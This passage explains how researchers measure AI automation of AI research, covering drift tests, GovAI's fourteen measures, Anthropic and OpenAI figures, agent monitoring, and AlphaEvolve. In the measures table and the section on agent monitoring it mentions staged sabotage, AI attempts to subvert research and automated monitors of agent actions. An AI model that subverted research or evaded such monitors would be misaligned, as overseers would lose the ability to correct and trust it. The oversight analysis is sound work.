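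Gardner removes luck by defining fitness as the average number of descendants a variant would have across everything that might have happened. Nobody can observe that average, so researchers compare the real population with a neutral baseline in which traits don't affect copying. For AI models, an analyst could keep the dates when variants appeared and disappeared, reassign their parents at random thousands of times, and count how often the selection term is at least as large as the real one.

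The field of artificial life, which studies evolving populations of programs, has used such comparisons for decades. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, wanted to distinguish evolution from mere change. They simulated bugs that searched a grid for food. Each bug had 1,024 genes, and each gene set its move in one situation. Moving used up food, so if bugs kept using a new gene over many generations, the gene probably gained them more food than it used. Bedau and Packard called the rate at which a population takes up useful new genes its evolutionary activity.

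Later researchers added a neutral shadow, a copy of the simulation without selection. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes one for a simulated ecosystem, in which the computer shuffles each round of population changes among the species. Comparing activity in the two versions gave a threshold of 50 individuals, above which a species' activity was very likely due to adaptation.

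To apply the method to prompts, tools or memory files that agents pass on, an analyst could count how often agents use each one. The evidence would be weaker than it was for the bugs, because an extra line in a prompt uses almost no resources and can survive without being useful. Growth would also distort the count, since activity could rise just because there were more agents. In *Flow-Lenia* (2025), two versions of an artificial world showed more evolutionary activity than the basic version, but the order reversed once the researchers divided by the total mass in each world. After Alastair Channon's program Geb became the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test for unbounded evolutionary activity, he thought it prudent to look for weaknesses in the test and found two.

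High activity would not show that people had lost control, either, because agents that people bred to do well on a benchmark could also score highly. Such breeding would be an example of extrinsic adaptation, towards a goal that someone has specified, which Bedau and Packard distinguish from intrinsic adaptation, which has no such goal.

Language is a closer parallel to AI models than simulated bugs are, because people copy words and also alter them. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, a preprint whose journal version appeared in 2017, asked whether changes in English went beyond drift, the random change that occurs when speakers simply repeat whichever forms they happen to hear. They used the Frequency Increment Test, which takes a form's share of use, $x$, at successive times, $t$, and rescales each step:

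$$Y_i = \frac{x_i - x_{i-1}}{\sqrt{2x_{i-1}(1-x_{i-1})(t_i-t_{i-1})}}$$

The divisor adjusts for the larger changes that chance produces when a share is near one half and when more time has passed. Under drift, the rescaled steps scatter around zero, so an average well away from zero counts as evidence of selection. The test does not require the population size, which nobody knows for a language.

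Ahern and colleagues applied it to 36 verbs in American texts from 1810 to 2009, and could reject drift for six. Four of the six were becoming irregular, although linguists generally expect verbs to become regular. For example, "snuck" was replacing "sneaked". With 36 tests at the 5% level, drift would be rejected for about two verbs by chance, but the overall spread of results also indicated that some verbs were under selection. Drift was stronger in rarer verbs. The team also showed that drift alone can produce a smooth S-shaped curve when researchers group the data into periods, so an S-shaped rise in some habit of AI models doesn't prove that selection favoured it.

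Results can also depend on the choice of test. Ahern and colleagues could not reject drift for the shift from "spilt" to "spilled" or from "burnt" to "burned". *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) uses another method and reports strong evidence against drift for both verbs. AI populations have much shorter histories than English, and analysts would do well to choose their test before seeing the data.

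Ruling out drift does not establish selection in Price's sense, because steady retraining in one direction also produces a trend that drift cannot explain. Forgetting produced such a trend among Nettle's singers, and Nettle therefore doubts that tests borrowed from genetics can identify selection in culture. If flattery rose faster than drift allows, an analyst would still need records of parentage to tell whether the systems that flattered more had left more descendants or whether each new version flattered more than its parent.

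## GovAI's fourteen measures of AI research automation

AI companies own most of the records that would show who makes which decisions inside them. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined the evidence on AI research automation, in which AI systems carry out parts of the research that produces AI systems. It found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Two months later, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed fourteen measures that companies and others could start to track. Five of them come close to measuring the share of training and release decisions that people have handed over to AI, though none measures exactly that.

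### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues describe AI research as choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The extent of automation is how much of this work AI does, from suggesting a hypothesis to running the whole sequence. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Three more terms follow from this:

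- Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs.
- Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which depends on expertise, staff time and monitoring tools.
- The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight that people actually achieve.

The definition of the gap leaves out capacity because a company can have good reviewers and not use them. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week that somebody ought to check. The staff have time to check 600 properly, but they check only 400 because a deadline is coming. The gap is 600 changes. The company could close a third of it by relaxing the deadline, and the rest would take more reviewers, better tools or fewer changes. The least certain number is the 1,000, since people disagree about how much checking is enough. Chan and colleagues therefore ask whether demand for checking is rising or falling, without trying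 to determine its level.

Automation could move the gap in either direction. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in ways human staff would not accept. They free researchers from routine coding, though the researchers may spend the extra time making models more capable, which raises the demand for oversight. Agents also produce more work to check, and people who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites some experimental support for this last worry. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, AI help impaired developers' understanding of a programming library they were learning and their ability to read and debug code.

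A wide gap can reduce breeders' control without replacing the breeders. People who approve a model without examining it still decide whether it gets copied, but they have little control over what they are copying.

### The fourteen measures

Chan and colleagues sort the measures into four groups by how a company would collect them. In the table, "progress" means the pace of AI progress, including the pace of safety research relative to other research. The last two columns give the paper's ratings, which are judgements, not trial results.

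| Group | Measure | What it bears on | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI scores on research tasks | Extent, progress | High | Low |
| | 2. AI compared with people and mixed teams | Extent, progress, demand | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Capacity | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Demand | High | Low to moderate |
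| | 5. Yearly fall in computing needed for a given score | Extent, progress | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Extent, progress, capacity | High | Low |
| | 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Extent, oversight achieved, demand | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | 8. How researchers spend their time | Extent, oversight achieved | Moderate | Low to moderate |
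| | 9. Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Oversight achieved, demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | 11. Number of researchers and spread of performance | Extent, progress, capacity, oversight achieved | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| | 12. How computing power divides among activities | Extent | Moderate to high | High |
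| | 13. Computing as a share of research spending | Extent | High | Moderate |
| | 14. What AI may do without human approval | Extent, demand | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The ninth measure tracks the oversight gap most directly. A company would take a random sample of AI-made code and analyses, and record who reviewed each item, any faults it had and how long they went unnoticed. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. They would be more worried, for instance, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were increasing.

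### High-stakes decisions and permissions

The seventh measure is a survey of the people who make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run, how to divide computing power among teams and whether to release a model. Respondents report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change. They also rate how crucial the AI's part was and describe the oversight they exercised. A company could attach the form to the sign-off that a training run already requires, so collecting answers would take little extra work. Deciding which decisions count as high-stakes would be harder. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of the answers as high because they would reveal strategy.

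Respondents may understate the AI's role to protect their own reputations, or they may misjudge it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refers to METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Respondents also may not see the options an AI rejected. If an AI system discards 97 of 100 possible experiments and a manager picks one of the remaining three, the manager can truthfully report having made the choice. The form would record that AI proposed the options, but an auditor would need to see the other 97 to judge how much the AI had decided.

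The fourteenth measure is a list of permissions. For each kind of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model, the company records whether an AI system needs human approval. The list covers the company's policy, while the survey covers what happens in practice. Companies that use agents already have to set such permissions, so the main work is gathering them from different teams and keeping the list current. A detailed list could show an attacker where the weak points are, but a summary would reveal less.

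Most of the fourteen measures record automation that has already happened, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A permission list could give earlier warning, because a company may change its rules before agents make much use of the new permissions. But the list may not reflect practice if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. It can also be too coarse. For example, if a rule lets agents start any experiment costing less than $10,000, one agent could spend almost $10 million without asking anyone by starting a thousand of them. A long list is also less alarming if the agents are very reliable.

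### Researchers' time

The eighth measure is how researchers divide their time. Software would monitor their screens and sort their activity into categories, some for research itself (writing code, designing experiments, reading papers) and others for working with AI (giving it instructions, reviewing its output, correcting its mistakes). The company would report the average and median share of time spent in each category. Someone would have to write the software, and staff may reasonably object to it. Reporting narrow categories could also expose a company's priorities to competitors, a risk that broad categories mostly avoid.

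Chan and colleagues think a shift in researchers' time from research to dealing with AI would be strong evidence of automation. The review category is harder to interpret. If researchers keep spending eight hours a week checking AI-written code while the amount of code triples, the chart shows no change, even though each line gets a third as much time. Dividing review time by output would reveal this, but not whether the reviewers were concentrating. The software also misses thinking that people do away from their desks, and a change in company priorities can change the figures as easily as automation can.

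The hours spent on a task are also a poor measure of its importance. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which the research institute Epoch AI published in 2024, some researchers' descriptions of their work suggested that sufficiently capable agents might automate half of their hours. One participant cautioned that the overall effect could be much larger or smaller than the hours implied.

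### Computing power and money

The twelfth measure is how a company divides its computing power among stages of training, evaluation, experiments, service to customers, and internal inference (running finished models for the company's own staff and agents). Companies already track computing closely to control costs, but they would need to add a classifier that labels each job and another for agents' logs. Competitors could learn a great deal about a company's resources from the results, and many leading companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training totals in 2024.

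Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power a company uses for internal inference with the amount it uses to serve customers, to separate automation from ordinary growth. Say a company uses 10 units on its own agents and 40 on customers. If both double, the company has grown. If the agents' use rises to 20 and the customers' stays at 40, the company has probably automated more of its work. But the ratio of internal to customer use also doubles if customer use falls to 20 while the agents' stays at 10, so an analyst needs the totals as well.

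Outsiders can estimate some of this from spending. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research computing costs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It also noted that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments may account for a larger share of spending than of calculations.

The thirteenth measure, the capital share, needs only the accounts:

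$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{computing costs for research}}{\text{all research spending}} \times 100$$

If AI takes over work that people used to do, spending should move from salaries to computing. The capital share of research spending is easy to calculate and shows broadly how a company divides its money without revealing its techniques. It is also easy to misread. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, with no other research costs, has a capital share of 80%. If higher chip prices then raise the cost of the same computing to $10 billion, the share rises to 83% without any automation.

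Falling prices can also hide automation. Suppose the same company instead replaces half its research staff with agents that use $1 billion of computing. Its capital share would be 90% at the old prices. If the price of computing halved that year, the company would spend $4.5 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff, a share of 82%. The capital share would therefore rise less in the year agents replaced half the researchers than in the year chips became more expensive.

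An auditor could reduce this problem by valuing each year's computing at a fixed price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes rental price indices for most major AI chips, which the firm builds by polling cloud companies and buyers. A fixed price would not correct for larger training runs, which raise the capital share even if people do all the same work as before. That effect may be large, since Anthropic's overall spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Chan and colleagues recommend using the twelfth measure alongside the thirteenth to distinguish spending on agents from spending on training.

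Comparing companies is even riskier. Epoch AI has collected figures for 2025 that allow a rough calculation of research computing as a share of combined spending on research computing and staff. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.9 billion on staff over the year, which gives 59%. The share was 75% at MiniMax for the first three quarters and 72% at Z.ai for the first half. The staff figures include people who do no research, and companies differ in what they pay, so these higher shares are weak evidence that the two smaller companies had automated more of their research.

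### Epoch's list of research tasks

These measures track how much a company uses AI, but not which parts of the job it uses AI for. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a United States database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists includes "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list for AI research alone, with over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to users. Joe Kwon worked on both the Epoch AI list and the GovAI paper.

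Each task gets a rating for how much current AI automates it:

| Rating | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient but does not change how people work |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the calls |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
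| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic has since used this scale for an index of its own research, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective and the list a first attempt. It split a task when the parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times, and divided more finely the tasks that call for "taste", such as judging whether to scale up a training recipe. Dividing the work differently could change the percentage. If 45 of 60 tasks are rated 4 or 5, the automated share is 75%, but splitting one of the other 15 tasks into five lowers it to 70%. Some tasks may also disappear, since AI systems might not need to write each other memos. If AI began to make progress by methods unlike human research, the list would not cover them.

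A simple percentage also treats every task as equally important. Chan and colleagues warn that research could be almost completely automated but still depend on people for one task, such as choosing its direction. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically, yet on a list of sixty tasks it would raise the automated share by less than two percentage points. The last task could also be the most important one for judging whether people still act as breeders.

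### A share of tasks and a share of decisions

Suppose that over three months AI agents write 90% of a company's 10,000 code changes, while people choose all 20 of its training runs. At a second company, people write all the code but always start the runs that an AI system ranks highest, so AI in effect chooses every run. The second company has given up more control over what its next model will be like, although the first looks more automated if we count only AI-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, which is also a share of tasks rather than of decisions.

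Researchers can measure the share of decisions that people and AI each make, at least for coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with its coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do and when it is finished) from execution (which files to change and what code to write), and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

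A decision share needs a separate figure for each kind of decision, because a combined total would be misleading. In a session with three planning decisions and twelve execution decisions, those averages would give Claude about 70% of all decisions, even though the user had made most of the ones that set the goal. The study also relied on a model to interpret the transcripts, and it left out sessions that run without a person, which account for a substantial share of use. Its subjects were users of a coding product, so the results do not show who chooses training runs at an AI company.

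### How a company could log a decision

Decisions often can't be neatly attributed to one party. If Claude offers three plans and the user replies "the second", both have contributed to the decision. A log could instead record who suggested each decision, who approved it and who could have stopped it. The entries below are invented examples.

| Decision | Suggested by | Approved by | Who could have stopped it |
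|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a small experiment into a full training run | An agent, from 40 candidates it had ranked | Head of training, after a two-hour review | Head of training or head of security |
| Remove a source of training data | An agent | An automatic rule | The engineer on duty, within 30 minutes |
| Release model B instead of model A | A product manager | The release committee | Any committee member |
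| Delete the only copy of an older model | An agent | A manager, 20 seconds after the request | The manager, until the deletion began |

AI suggested three of these four decisions, and one went ahead without a person's approval. Somebody could have stopped all four, although the engineer had only half an hour to do so and might have been asleep. These three counts give different impressions of how much AI decides, so a company that published only one could choose the most flattering. The log should also keep the rejected candidates, so that an auditor could check whether the head of training ever chose a candidate other than the one the agent recommended. Most of the entries could come from systems that already record approvals. But the full log, like the seventh measure, would reveal the company's strategy, so outside auditors are more likely to see it than the public.

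The manager who took 20 seconds points to a weakness in any count of approvals. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and that a person can do this at Epoch AI's level 4. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If nobody on the team could explain an important aspect, work on that piece would stop until somebody could. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release models.

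A company could use such audits to correct its log. For example, if people approved 90 of 100 decisions, and auditors found that the approvers understood 12 of a random 20 of those 90, the best estimate of informed approvals is 54. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters of all decisions.

Bodkin and colleagues also object that GovAI doesn't set a level for its measures at which a company should act. Their audits do set one, a minimum grade, though auditors would have to judge what deserves it. Precise limits have a drawback too. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one respondent said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. For example, an increase in chip prices could push a company over a limit of 85% on the capital share.

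## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report about AI doing their research

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of how much AI contributes to their own research. OpenAI described how its researchers use agents, and eleven days later Anthropic introduced an index of how far its Claude models have automated its research. Google's best-known figure is older and measures only the share of its new code that AI writes.

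### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic began by listing the work its researchers do, using a sample of Slack messages and other work records. In July 2026 it sampled 20% of activity each week, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, and an agent based on Claude catalogued about 15,000 tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic grouped the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes, with 378 in the most detailed layer. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

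At level 3, which Anthropic calls "collaborates", a person directs Claude closely. At level 4, "leads", the person only supervises. For example, Claude leads if an engineer asks it to find out why a training run keeps crashing and later checks the repair. If the engineer picks each possible cause and tells Claude how to test it, they are collaborating. Claude can therefore lead a task without having chosen the problem. At level 5, as Mint describes it, an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved.

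Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% was at level 3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5.

The share of work above a cut-off can jump when practice changes only slightly. Suppose a quarter of all tasks were just below level 4 in February and just above it in August. The reported share would rise from 0 to 25%, even though people were directing those tasks only slightly less. About two-thirds of the work is now at level 3, so another small change could produce another jump.

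The percentage also depends on how much weight each kind of task carries. If researchers spend a hundred hours debugging for every hour choosing experiments, debugging counts a hundred times as much in an index weighted by hours, but the same in an index that weights every category equally. Changes in the work matter too, because people might hand over old tasks and take on new ones that an older list lacks. According to TecnoAndroid, Anthropic compared its July tasks with a set from January and found no increase in wholly new tasks that people were doing.

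Because Claude rates work that Claude took part in, its mistakes may be biased in one direction. If it wrongly rated one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4 and made no other mistakes, about 7 of the 26 points would be spurious. The February figure of 1% is mildly reassuring, since a rater that often made this mistake should have found more level 4 work then, provided that plenty of work was already at level 3. It would be better to have people rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Even they would have trouble with some cases, because a Slack message may show that an engineer approved a result but not how carefully the engineer read it.

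Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors agents, which suggest that people can watch little of the work directly. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Software checks every action before an agent takes it, and in a sample of more than a billion decisions it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so the figures do not show how often researchers check the quality of an agent's work, but supervision at level 4 can't mean that somebody watches each action.

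### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defines an intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. Four agents running for just over six hours each alongside one researcher would produce the August ratio. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Use was also uneven, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices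 and a researcher at the 90th percentile using more than $7,000.

OpenAI found that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if, for example, 60 of 100 such tasks succeeded and 33 of the 60 needed help, agents completed only 27 of the 100 by themselves. OpenAI also found that success rates generally rose from January to July, although an AI classifier judged the outcomes and the company excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

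OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, a sign of change that does not depend on a classifier. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone. One team has also stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. This suggests that agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, which is research work but far from deciding what to research.

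### Shares of code, and why the figures cannot be compared

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic's figure of over 80% is for code merged, or accepted, into its shared programs in May 2026. The figures are nineteen months apart, so they are not a fair basis for ranking the two companies.

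Lines of code are also a poor measure of contribution. If a person solves one problem in 100 lines and an AI system solves an equally hard one in 400, the AI has written 80% of the code but done half of the work. Once code can be written quickly, other steps limit progress. At Anthropic, the limit is human review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole.

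Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale of automation levels to tasks, while OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research activities to sort the tokens (fragments of text) that its agents produce. A company's agents could produce text for every activity on that list without leading any of them.

| Figure | What it counts | What could move it without any change in who does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 26% | Research work that Claude leads, as Claude rates it | A rater with a looser idea of supervision |
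| OpenAI's 3.1 | Agents' running time in eight-hour days, per day of human work | Slower agents, or several agents attempting the same task |
| OpenAI's "over half" | Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in which a person intervened | Researchers counting brief clarifications as interventions |
| Anthropic's 80% | Merged code that Claude wrote | Longer programs for the same job |
| Google's quarter | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted | More routine code in the total |

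### Whether research has sped up

If AI were doing much of the important work, models should be improving faster. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability improvements. In August, the company wrote in the public version of a risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in a private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

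METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing staff and studying internal data. It concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

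The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

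METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone, but it stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the 80% is right, progress without AI's help would be running at 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved the acceleration by scaling up training compute faster than before.

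In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Both figures can be right. If 55% of research goes twelve times as fast and the rest goes no faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

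Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, when it announced in an amendment to its share sale prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. The change may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early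 warning threshold already.

### Feedback loops and open-ended research

Even if AI doubles the pace of research, the pace won't necessarily keep rising. Many forecasts of explosive progress, including one by Cunningham and colleagues (2026), assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, so that each model would speed up work on the next. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how large each gain is compared with the last. Suppose a new model raises the pace of research by 20 points, which then leads to another gain. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total approaches 40 points, but if the gains stay the same size, the pace keeps rising until computing power, data or ideas run short.

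One year of benchmark scores cannot establish which case applies. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

People's judgement could be one such bottleneck. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can take over an entire project. The team gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would grade conference submissions.

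The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but ruled them out after tests on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

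The sample was only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents used older models than the unreleased ones METR studied, so newer models might do better. But the result fits METR's finding that AI mostly speeds up research as an assistant. An agent can do most of the work on a project and still be bad at judging which ideas to pursue further.

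### Making variants and choosing among them

These figures are good evidence that AI now helps make new variants. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents write research code and monitor training runs. However, leading a research task is different from designing a model. Claude could be leading a quarter of the tasks by debugging software and preparing data while people decide what the next Claude should be like. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

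There is much less evidence about who does the selecting. OpenAI states that people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. It also found that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. But that fraction is a poor measure of agents' influence on decisions, because a recommendation can be very short. An agent might produce 50,000 words of code and logs and then a ten-word recommendation to scale up one model and drop another. The recommendation would be a tiny share of the agent's tokens even if researchers always followed it.

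In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. People could therefore take resources away from one lineage within days. OpenAI found signs that researchers had put the computing power to other uses, but it did not count how often agents had proposed those uses.

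A company could measure selection more directly by recording who chose its training runs and releases, as GovAI's survey of high-stakes decisions would do. Smaller choices also matter, such as which experimental results to keep or discard. More experiments mean more of these choices, and the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, although the available computing power had also grown. In automated search, a program discards the weaker candidates, using a scoring rule that people have usually written.

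## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In evolutionary search, a common form of automated search, software keeps an archive of scored programs, picks some as parents, and has a language model rewrite their code. It then scores the new programs, decides which to keep, and repeats the process. Older genetic algorithms did much the same but usually altered programs at random. A language model can read the code and the earlier scores, so more of its changes are likely to help.

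Suppose a delivery company wants a program for packing parcels into vans. It scores each program by the share of van space the program fills, and its archive can hold three programs.

| Program | Parent | Score | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | in the archive at the start | 80% | stays |
| B | in the archive at the start | 70% | goes |
| C | in the archive at the start | 60% | goes |
| D | A | 78% | stays |
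| E | C | 84% | stays |

If a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, the software draws A 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%. Suppose it draws A and C. The language model changes A into D, which is slightly worse, and C into E, which is the best program so far. The software keeps the top three programs, and the archive's average score rises from 70% to about 81%. Because E descends from C, the worst of the original three, a search that only rewrote its best program would have missed it.

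The company chose the score and left the rest to the software. If tight packing crushes the parcels at the bottom, the score will not show it.

Researchers often call such a score a program's fitness, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) does. The score differs from the number of descendants a program leaves, because the software may never draw a high-scoring program as a parent.

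### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user defines what to achieve, and the system finds out how (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The user also writes the evaluator, a function that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. Two Gemini models then propose edits, a faster one that supplies many ideas and a more capable one that supplies fewer but better ones.

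The evaluator can work in stages, so that tests that need little computing remove faulty programs before more demanding tests begin. Evaluating one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing. The archive is based partly on methods that save the best program of each kind and methods that let separate groups of programs evolve side by side, which keeps one design from crowding out all the others.

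Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity. These grades can guide the search or eliminate a candidate. With this option on, AI helps select the variants as well as write them.

The announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports three uses inside Google:

- **Data-centre scheduling.** A computer can run out of memory while its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. For every million machines, that is the work of about 7,000.
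- **Chip code.** AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a coming version of Google's AI chip, the TPU. The new circuit had to pass checks that it still computed the same results, and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* adds that the chip's designers validated the change.
- **Gemini training.** AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication routine by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Together the two figures imply that the routine had taken up about a twentieth of the training time.

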